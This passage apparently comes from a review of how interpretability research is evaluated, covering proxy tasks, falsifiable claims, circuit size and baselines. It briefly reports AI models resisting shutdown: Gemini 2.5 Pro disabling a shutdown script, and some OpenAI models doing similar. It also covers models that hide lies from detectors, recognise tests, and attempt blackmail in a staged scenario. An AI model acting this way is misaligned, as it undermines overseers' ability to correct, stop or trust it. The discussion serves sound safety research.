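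The team acknowledges that researchers who optimise a proxy task too hard may drift away from the goal. Its example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now" in its reasoning. If 95 of the 100 lies in a test set come with such an admission, the detector catches 95% of the lies, but it would catch none from a model that had learned not to write such things down.

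Google DeepMind recommends that researchers regularly look for ways their task could diverge from the goal, and change the task when it does. This is sensible but depends on judgement. Researchers can run an experiment this year to check whether sparsity helps people, but nobody can yet check whether success on Sonnet 4.5 predicts success on a much more capable model. Barez and colleagues list "the proxy fidelity problem" among the field's open problems.

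Jack Lindsey, whose team did the Sonnet 4.5 work, uses objective tasks mainly as a final check and is wary of relying on them during research. His team found several directions that stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not lead it to attempt blackmail in an invented scenario. If the researchers had searched for whichever direction produced the most blackmail, they might have found one that simply makes the model behave badly. The blackmail rate would then no longer have measured what the model does when it believes a situation is real.

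In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gave another reason to choose tasks carefully. An objective task helps researchers avoid fooling themselves, but what they find may be true and still useless, so he wants the task to be a decent proxy for something that matters.

### Following curiosity

Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, responded to Nanda's team with the story of Galileo, who improved the magnification of the newly invented telescope from threefold to twentyfold. The Venetian senate saw its military value and doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, where it had no military use, and discovered moons orbiting Jupiter.

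Bau thinks AI gives researchers a second example of intelligence, one they can take apart. He urges them to ask what thinking and meaning are "even if there is no practical reason to answer these questions".

Orgad and colleagues cite Bau for the claim, in their paraphrase, that nobody can yet predict which techniques will lead to useful findings. Bau comes closest to saying this when he writes that Galileo could not have guessed what he would see, but his main argument is that some questions are worth answering whether or not the answers are useful.

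A reader named Davi objected that Galileo's curiosity had a purpose, since he was already trying to settle the great scientific disputes of his time. Bau agreed and revised the essay. Galileo's story is also a single success, so we can't tell from it how often undirected research leads nowhere.

Nanda's team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though its members disagree about how many. The team thinks too many already do, because they enjoy this kind of work. It limits its own exploratory projects to about two weeks, after which the researchers look for a task that confirms what they have found.

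Bau's position has something in common with the 2017 paper's. Doshi-Velez and Kim include scientific understanding among their five cases of incompleteness. Bau considers expanding human insight the most important aim of interpretability, and praises the chess study for this reason. Both positions require that someone learn something from the work, but not that it have a practical use.

### Claims that can be proved wrong

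Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, want interpretability to add to benchmark scores by showing how a model reaches its answers. Two models can give the same answers for different reasons, and one of them may fail as soon as conditions change. They argue that claims about a model's internals have to meet three standards before anyone can rely on them for this:

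- **Falsifiable.** A targeted test could show that the claim is wrong. Someone who wants to repair a fault needs this, because a repair based on a false cause may fail.
- **Reproducible.** Researchers find the same mechanism on repeated runs and on different kinds of input.
- **Predictive.** The claim helps researchers anticipate failures before they happen.

Researchers can test claims about a network's internals on the model itself, without a user. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a translation model uses a masculine word for "doctor", and a researcher finds a neuron that is active whenever it does so. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could stand for "doctor" or for "man". Only the first reading suggests that the model assumes doctors are men. Tests on similar data can't show which reading is right, but tests on sentences about female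 doctors and male nurses could.

Lee and colleagues think many current claims about features fall short. Changing a feature often affects several behaviours, the effect varies between similar inputs, and different features can appear to cause the same behaviour. In one case they cite, researchers used chat data to find an SAE feature for refusing requests, but the feature did not generalize to ordinary web text.

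Their standard of falsifiability comes from Leavitt and Morcos (2020), who criticised researchers in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* for using pictures of a network's components to build intuitions instead of testable hypotheses. Leavitt and Morcos presented their advice as more about research practice than about the definitions and aims that Doshi-Velez and Kim had discussed, so it supplements the 2017 paper.

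A claim can meet all three standards and still help nobody, as Nanda's remark about true but useless findings implies. One success that Lee and colleagues describe also depended on people. The model first predicts concepts chosen by medical experts, then uses them to assess arthritis in knee X-rays. It became significantly more accurate after experts corrected it, which they could do because it used their concepts.

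### Does the 2017 paper cover this kind of research?

Doshi-Velez and Kim did not write about circuits or SAE features, but their paper does not exclude them. They mention that philosophers regard some explanations as accounts of a mechanism, and include a model's internal structure among the things that may need explaining.

How far Doshi-Velez and Kim's standards apply depends on what researchers claim. The paper's rule is that an evaluation should match the claim being made, and the table extends that rule to claims about a network's internals.

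| Claim | Evidence that would match it |
|---|---|
| These components produce the model's answer on this task. | Causal tests on the model |
| This SAE reconstructs activations better with the same number of active features. | A computed score |
| People can tell what these features stand for. | People doing a simplified task |
| These features help auditors find hidden objectives. | Auditors working with and without the features |

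On this reading, a paper that claims only to have found a circuit doesn't need a user study.

Doshi-Velez and Kim use the word "interpretable" more strictly. They wrote that "human evaluation is essential to assessing interpretability", and they define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand. If researchers say that a circuit makes a model interpretable in this sense, they need evidence about people, either from their own experiment or from an earlier one that validated the score they use.

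Barez and colleagues define interpretability differently, as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, without saying how well anyone else must understand the result. They can reject the 2017 definition without contradicting themselves, but then they can't assume that their own explanations will bring the benefits Doshi-Velez and Kim expected, such as a doctor noticing a dangerous rule.

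### How long can a method stay immature?

Because Doshi-Velez and Kim didn't say when a method stops being immature, how their exemption applies to circuits is a matter of interpretation.

Doshi-Velez and Kim allow immature methods to be evaluated without human subjects, and this allowance arguably still covers methods for finding circuits. Orgad and colleagues describe interpretability as young compared with other sciences and note that the models it studies took their current form only in the past five years. Different methods also still give different results about which connections matter, and testing whether people can use a circuit makes little sense if the circuit is wrong.

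The case for delaying tests with people is weaker for explanations of single units and features, because these tests are small enough to run while a method is still being developed. Borowski and colleagues needed only ten participants for their first experiment, and Paulo and Belrose took their intruder test themselves.

A method can also be mature enough for one purpose and not for another. Once a company uses a technique to help decide whether to release a model, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, the technique's immaturity doesn't justify failing to test how well it informs that decision. The same technique may still be experimental as a way to explain the model to the public.

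The Google DeepMind team sets a deadline in advance for an exploratory project to find a task, and allows one extension. The 2017 paper has no such deadline. Two weeks would be far too short for a whole research field, but researchers who rely on the exemption could at least say which result would end it. For example, they might promise to test a circuit-finding method with people once its circuits stay faithful on new kinds of sentences.

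### Explanations too large to understand

Under the 2017 definition, an accurate circuit with thousands of connections would not make a behaviour interpretable to someone who couldn't follow it. Orgad and colleagues are more explicit, calling understandability "orthogonal" to faithfulness, meaning an explanation can have either without the other.

One response is to organise the circuit into a hierarchy, which Doshi-Velez and Kim thought might make explanations easier to use. Suppose a circuit has 2,000 connections and a reader can handle seven groups at a time. If each group divides into seven smaller ones, four levels are enough, because 7 × 7 × 7 × 7 = 2,401. The reader could start with seven summaries and examine the details only where they matter.

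This works only if someone can accurately describe each group's function in a few words. The evidence so far is not encouraging. The published groups of circuit components that Haklay and colleagues scored were not very distinct, and new concepts slowed readers down in the experiments with alien recipes.

Another response is to accept an incomplete explanation. Nanda's team believes that some clear structure underlies the main features of a network's behaviour, but that many messier rules of thumb also affect performance. The team is willing to leave those rules unexplained. A partial explanation may be enough to find the usual cause of a common behaviour, but the gap is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to rule out a rare and dangerous behaviour, because the cause could be in the unexplained part.

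Researchers could also give the whole circuit to an AI agent and ask the agent questions about it. The circuit might then be useful without any person understanding it. But the researchers would be relying on the agent's account, which needs its own test of faithfulness.

### Does beating a baseline show understanding?

In the Sonnet 4.5 work, the best method used a direction that researchers had found by comparing just two prompts, and SAE features did no better. Nanda's team describes the researchers' understanding of the model as highly incomplete and the main result as an application. The work therefore did something useful that simpler methods would have struggled to do, but it explained little about how the model recognises a test.

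Researchers can also understand a behaviour without beating any baseline. Nanda's team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down while it was solving maths problems. From the model's written reasoning, they suspected that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. They never examined the model's internals. Their explanation may not apply to every model, since other researchers found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction.

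In the Gemini case, the evidence came from a prediction that would probably have failed if the explanation had been wrong. Research on hallucination, in which a model makes up facts, provides an example that does use the model's internals. Researchers supervised by the Google DeepMind team found SAE features that seemed to be active on the names of people or things the model knew facts about. If the features represent recognition, changing them should affect whether the model attempts an answer, and it did. Depending on the change, the model either invented answers when it should have said it didn't know or declined to answer simple questions.

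Someone could get a similar effect by searching for a direction that makes a model output "I don't know", but that would reveal little about recognition. The team considers this result more informative because they found the features without looking for anything related to declining to answer.

The team therefore asks for different evidence depending on the contribution. Researchers who propose a method should compare it with simpler ones, and researchers who claim to understand something should make nontrivial predictions and test them. Lee and colleagues similarly require claims to be falsifiable and predictive.

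If researchers make a successful prediction using an explanation they wrote, the explanation is probably at least partly correct, but other people may not be able to use it. The researchers could test this with a form of forward simulation, in which people who had not worked on the project read the explanation and predict what the model will do.
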